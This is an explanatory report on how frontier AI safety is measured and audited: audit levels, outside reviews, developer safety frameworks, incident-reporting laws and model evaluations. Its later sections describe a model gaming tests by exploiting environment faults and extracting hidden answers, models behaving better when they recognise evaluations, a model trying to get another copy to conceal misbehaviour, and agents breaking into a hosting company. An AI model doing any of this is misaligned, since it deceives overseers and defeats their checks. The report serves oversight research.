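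A refinery might calculate ten indicators from one maintenance database. If staff mark repairs as complete without doing them, all ten may look good. Suppose each indicator has a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly favourable. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million, but if they all came from the same false entries, it would be 20 per cent. A manager who sees ten good results may be far more confident than the evidence justifies.

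A shared assumption can have the same effect. An AI developer might run ten tests of whether a model deceives people, all of which rely on the model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, all ten results will be too favourable. An outside evaluator who repeated the tests would be an independent source but would probably make the same mistake. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would help more, even if they came from the developer.

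### What an AI auditor could conclude

An auditor of a frontier AI developer might spend three weeks testing one model or several years examining the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The levels indicate how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

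| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could remain hidden | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | The tests revealed no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to models' internal workings, company records and staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training of models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
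| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training of a model above an agreed size | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

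Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, there had been a few early audits at AAL-1. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon, but were unsure. Their cost figures are also loose estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

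The levels are useful because they require an auditor to state what an audit could have missed. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, much as the colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. At AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

An accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. The auditor may examine a well-protected public product while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards internally. A developer can also change a model's filters or give it new tools a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

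### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in Risk Reports, published under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, have examined some of these reports. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report containing five passages that the public could not see.

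The reviewers do not always agree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

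Under these terms, readers know when evidence is missing, which protects them from one kind of deception. They still can't check the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and free to disagree.

### An index rated by the company's own models

The extent to which AI has taken over Anthropic's research matters for safety, because automation could make new models arrive faster than people can test them. An index of research automation that Anthropic published in September 2026 found that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

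The source of the index is therefore not very independent. A company's model may overrate work by similar models, or its ratings may reflect its developers' idea of what counts as leading a project. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, a constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but an outsider can't tell from the percentages whether the bias was constant. An evaluator with access could re-rate a random sample of the work. In a sample of 200, a true share of 26 per cent would normally appear as between 20 and 32 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a large exaggeration.

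METR carried out a separate investigation using different evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated from test scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

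These figures measure different things, so they need not match. A programmer may write code 12 times as fast but still wait a week for a model to train. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, both for this reason and because staff had answered them with little effort. METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. It uses scores from Anthropic's index of test results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. METR reached its conclusions independently, but much of its data came from Anthropic.

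METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR had access to models the company had not released and included them. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, so they could see problems that a visitor would miss. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

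Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic was to pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator.

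OpenAI had moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

The arrangements resemble Gujarat's old rules in some important ways.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
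| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may use their own money |
| Who repeats the work? | No routine repeats | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | The accord does not specify |
| Who can penalise bad results? | The regulator | The regulator | The accord creates no penalties |

The evidence from Gujarat doesn't show that AI evaluators falsify their results. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for small clients, and some sold reports for less than the measurements cost. AI evaluators are few and depend on their reputations, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But they also depend on developers for access. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*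 reports that the two groups stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

That investigation also shows how much outsiders rely on the company for evidence. The evaluators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

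Even an independent evaluator with full access may have poor tests. Dust levels have a legal limit and an established method of measurement. AI evaluations are less reliable, and researchers told NPR that they often can't predict how systems will behave outside the settings tested. Choosing and paying evaluators differently would make their reports more honest, but would not solve this problem.

### Security and trade secrets

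Developers have two main reasons to limit what outsiders see or publish. Some details could help criminals misuse a model, and others could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

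The safety argument is plausible, but it also serves the company's commercial interest, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to decide. The same facts may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger, as is the case here with the causes of faster progress.

The two companies have also disagreed with evaluators about who controls the final text. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over publications. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

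Several proposals would protect secrets without leaving the developer to decide alone what to withhold. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors could publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Giving a regulator the full report seems the most useful proposal, because the regulator can then judge whether the redactions are justified. The regulator would need the expertise to do so and the power to act.

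Other measures under discussion would weaken the evaluators. The companies have considered having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, which might discourage staff from speaking freely. They have also considered barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at the same time. This would keep secrets from passing between companies, but evaluators who see only one company can't compare its safeguards with those of others.

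Staff may already have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less. A company could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before the evaluators arrive, which information staff may share with them.

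## What do frontier AI developers report about safety now?

Many frontier AI developers publish a safety framework. A good framework would also work as a measurement system by specifying what the company will measure, which results would require action, and what that action will be.

### From a tolerated risk to a pair of thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system could work, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it commits not to exceed, ideally expressed as the chance of a given amount of harm in a year. In aviation a regulator sets this figure, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI. When they wrote, no developer had set an explicit tolerance. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through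 the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

The developer then builds a risk model, which breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates how likely each step is, much as nuclear analysts do for damage to a reactor's core. Experts have to supply some of the estimates. For example, a developer could ask a panel which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would be a more useful test than most AI benchmarks, because a score would correspond to an estimated change in risk.

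Finally, the developer uses the risk model to set thresholds in pairs. The first is for a key risk indicator, usually an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The second is for a key control indicator, such as the share of attempted misuse that a safeguard blocks. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the developer can't achieve that, it has to stop development until it can.

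Different dangers need different control indicators. Some would measure how well a company protects a model from theft, and others how well it prevents people with ordinary access from misusing it. If a model might cause harm without being directed to, the company would also need positive evidence that it won't. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide such evidence with high confidence.

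### A worked pair for cyber attack

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must protect it from theft to a specified level. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. They don't show a calculation behind these numbers, but a simple one can illustrate how such a rule would work. The calculation here keeps their risk tolerance but concerns criminals who use the model as ordinary customers, and its other figures are invented.

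Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to use the model for an attack that would cost at least $500 million. Then

expected attacks per year = 20 × share of groups that get past the safeguards × extra chance of success that the model gives each group

When the expected number of attacks is small, it nearly equals the chance of an attack, so the tolerance allows 0.01 expected attacks a year.

| Score on the hacking test | Extra chance of success per group | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards |
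|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 60% | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1% |

Without any safeguards, a model that scores 40 per cent just stays within the tolerance, so 40 per cent is the natural first threshold for the risk indicator. At 60 per cent, the safeguards must stop 95 per cent of the groups to keep the model within the tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, the score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third, so a company that can't stop more than 95 per cent of groups shouldn't release a model that scores much above 60 per cent.

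To measure the control indicator, the company could hire skilled testers to try to get past the safeguards. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if 59 independent attempts all failed, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of attempts succeed. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent succeed would take 299 failed attempts, each of which might occupy an expert team for days. Even then, real criminals might be more persistent than the testers.

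The risk can also grow while the model and its safeguards stay the same. If 80 groups a year try instead of 20, the risk from a model that scores 60 per cent will be four times the tolerance. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also monitor outside conditions, such as how much criminals use AI.

The extra chance of success is the least certain number in the calculation, because it comes from expert judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real risk remains difficult with current methods. But a written estimate is still useful, because critics who think it is too low can substitute their own and calculate how much stronger the safeguards would need to be.

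### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with this ideal. They derived 65 weighted criteria from the work of Campos and colleagues and scored each framework on each one. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

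| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column combines the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of practices that at least one competitor has already promised to follow. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established roles from other industries, such as an executive responsible for risk. The remaining 46 percentage points represent practices that no company had fully adopted.

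The combined score is lowest for risk analysis, the category that includes the pairs of indicators. No company stated a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't specify what chance of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds on risk indicators. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to a criminal would be meaningful.

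Control indicators were weaker still. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its restrictions). None showed that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

A numerical safety threshold is not enough without an explanation of why it was chosen. In its evidence for an earlier edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, described two thresholds that xAI adopted in August 2025. The company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The institute found that xAI had not connected either threshold to a specific harm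 scenario or to any safeguard. A model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of MASK cases would pass, and xAI did not explain in its policy why that was acceptable.

Developers have some reason to avoid firm numbers, since nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be practical under such uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence for not stating an exact risk tolerance, but a much weaker one for being vague about jailbreaks, because a company can test how often they succeed.

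Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so a company with good safeguards would score badly if its policy was short, and a company could score well even if it broke its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card (a published account of its tests), although its framework had committed it to sharing results. The scores also reflect whether a company has a threshold, but not whether it is low enough to be useful.

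These scores come from a source that is only partly independent. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, the nonprofit whose staff also led the work behind the criteria. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they treated G42 generously. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed.

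### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June and graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

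Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored higher than D+ for existential safety.

The index supports Stelling and colleagues on indicators. The evidence for its winter 2025 edition described Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk indicators as primarily qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. In the 2026 edition, the institute advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. But the two assessments aren't fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's set of indicators and drew on its evidence for the section on frameworks, although the institute's own experts decided the grades.

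Most of the index measures what companies publish. The main exception is the area on current harms, which includes test results and reported incidents. The institute can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, since companies rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that their official statements are true. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Answering it is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, an area with the same weight in the overall grade as risk assessment. A secretive company will therefore get a low grade even if its safeguards are good.

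Mistral, which came last, objected that the index did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't monitor the use of a downloaded model as it can when the model runs on its own computers. But a developer also can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, which makes testing before release more important.

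The index is better at detecting changes in policy than changes in risk. In July the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anyone can check this by comparing versions of the policies. The institute also concluded that public commitments were an unreliable proxy for safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which is a reason for caution about the index's grades.

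### Anthropic's roadmap and Risk Reports

Anthropic's first framework resembled the system that Campos and colleagues later described. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the framework defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It provides for Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of goals for improving safeguards. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when not required to.

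The old thresholds had become hard to apply. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an indicator that nobody can measure precisely, though a report does not oblige anyone to act the way crossing a threshold did.

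Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on how it is defined. One of Anthropic's thresholds referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified the first meaning. Its staff later estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which would have been far beyond the threshold under the second meaning. METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast is much closer to the threshold Anthropic chose, although METR compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025, while the threshold refers to 2018 to 2024.

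The roadmap lets outsiders follow what the company planned and what it did. The table lists some of the goals and their status in May 2026, according to Anthropic.

| Goal | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious research projects on security | Met |
| Report internally on how data retention could improve safeguards | Met; Anthropic then decided not to set a further goal |
| Finish the first phase of the security projects by 15 May | Postponed to 30 September |
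| Test safeguards in-house better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do together | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | Due 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic said it postponed the security projects to put more resources into the broader list of improvements. It said it dropped the further goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would continue that work. Both reasons may be sound, but a company that was behind schedule could give the same ones. Publishing the changes is still useful, because Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the frameworks appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

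Most of these goals measure activity, in Hopkins's sense. Finishing a report or starting a research project shows that people did some work, but not that the models became harder to steal or misuse. The goal of outperforming the bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find jailbreaks, comes closest to measuring a result. Outsiders can't check progress on the list of security improvements without knowing what is on it. Anthropic withholds some details from the public to avoid helping attackers and to protect trade secrets. It gives the full version to its permanent staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

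The roadmap has no control threshold for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers adapt. That is a fair reason not to guarantee a future success rate, but it doesn't prevent the company from reporting how often its testers get past the safeguards now.

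### Levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. High requires safeguards against misuse and theft. At Critical, OpenAI also commits to halting further development until adequate safeguards exist. It reports the levels and the supporting tests in system cards, which it publishes with new models.

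One of OpenAI's thresholds is unusually precise. A model would be Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it could produce advances as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. Most of the other thresholds describe capabilities in words, so the company has more room for judgement when it assigns a level.

Levels are easy for a board or regulator to act on, but they hide differences between models. A model just short of High gets the same classification as one far below it, though the first may need only a small improvement to reach High. The test results in a system card can show this gap if the company publishes enough of them. The Future of Life Institute also criticised OpenAI's procedure for acting on the results, because the company's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute recommended removing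 that power and assessing models before staff use them widely internally.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". For each level that concerns misuse, it recommends a degree of protection against theft, on a scale from RAND, and explains the choice. Each level and its recommended protection are close to a pair of indicators, and Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind their highest score for justifying its pairs, though only 50 per cent. For models that might work against their developers, however, the company called its levels exploratory and set no standard of acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the framework's addition of this kind of risk, but found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

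Meta's July 2025 framework would stop development only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model may no longer be unique. This kind of measure can fall because the rest of the industry has become more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that similarly took competitors' practices into account, and warned that such comparisons could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

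### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

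Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code calls for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with a margin for error. Few of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed would meet that standard.

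The laws also require developers to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version largely adopts California's definition of an incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
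| What developers must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model or loss of control over it that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
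| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | AI Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if the model used it to undermine the developer's controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

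If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) but nobody was hurt, a company that had signed the European Code would have to report the theft within five days. SB 53 would not require a report, because it covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If police arrested someone who had used a model to work on a biological weapon but had not yet harmed anyone, the case would probably fall outside both definitions, even though such a near miss would be among the most informative events an overseer could learn about.

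The deadlines mostly start when a company discovers an incident or its model's involvement in one, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report. SB 53 partly compensates by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, once a year.

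### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A board committee could still make a difference by requiring managers to set measurable thresholds and say what they would do when a model crossed one.

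## How well do the AI safety indicators in use meet the criteria?

Frontier AI developers and their evaluators produce six main kinds of indicator: tests of what a model can do, tests of what it tends to do, tests of safeguards, counts of incidents, measures of safety effort, and reports from staff. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has been able to check any of these indicators against one.

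### What a model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a long research project without help. METR summarises many such tests as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

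| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tests. Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids that assumption, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

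Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, the model would be well below it by METR's standard method and well above it by either alternative. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

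Capability tests are better at ruling out a danger than at measuring it. If a model fails a task after skilled people have tried hard to make it succeed, it probably can't cause a harm that requires that task. But a high score only shows that the harm may be possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that scores on tests of AI research can show that automation is getting closer, but may not show how far away it is, because real research has vaguer aims, takes longer and involves more coordination than the test tasks. Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models get top marks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

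These tests do well on data availability because companies run them for every major model. Controllability is more complicated, because a developer largely controls its models' capabilities but usually wants to increase them, since customers pay for them. An overseer should therefore use the score to decide which safeguards a model needs, without rewarding or punishing the developer for the score itself.

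Outsiders can run the tests, but on the developer's terms. Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What a model tends to do

Other evaluations test whether a model will deceive, sabotage or cheat when it has the opportunity. They could be more relevant than capability tests to the danger of a model acting against its developer, because a model that can sabotage research causes harm that way only if it tries to. But the results are relevant only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere, and there is growing evidence that models can distinguish tests from other situations.

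Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of six open-weight models as each read 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the average difference in activity to score how much new prompts resembled an evaluation. In the best-performing layer of every model, a random question from an honesty test scored higher than a random message from a real user more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

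The models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. An AI judge found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, and the internal scores hardly predicted which answers would contain one. An evaluator who only read the answers could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had not distinguished the test from ordinary use. When the researchers shifted some models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often.

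Test questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so the scores may partly reflect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Heidari et al., 2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that the internal signals remained after the prompts were rewritten, which makes it less likely that style is the whole explanation. However, the study measured what models represent and say about tests, not whether they behave worse when nobody is testing them.

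Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that a model that detects a test may behave more safely to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of reasoning about a test affect behaviour differently, and that evaluators should report how often each occurs instead of a single rate. An overseer therefore can't adjust a result by applying a fixed correction for test awareness.

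If models behave better in the tests they recognise, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised × reduction in those tests)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and misbehaves 90 per cent less often in the tests it recognises. The evaluation will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.56 per cent. If its successor misbehaves in 4 per cent of real tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the evaluation will show 0.58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rate of misbehaviour in real tasks could double while the indicator hardly changes.

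Heidari and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. An outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. That decision was more useful to an overseer than a reassuring number would have been.

A low rate of visible misbehaviour can be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported them, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning. Such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions there. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, a model had tried to get another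 copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

The measured rate also depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. METR believes that its instructions and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator should therefore report how many times it ran the test, what it told the model, which safeguards were on and what it counted as misbehaviour. Two models' rates are comparable only if these conditions were the same.

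### Whether safeguards work

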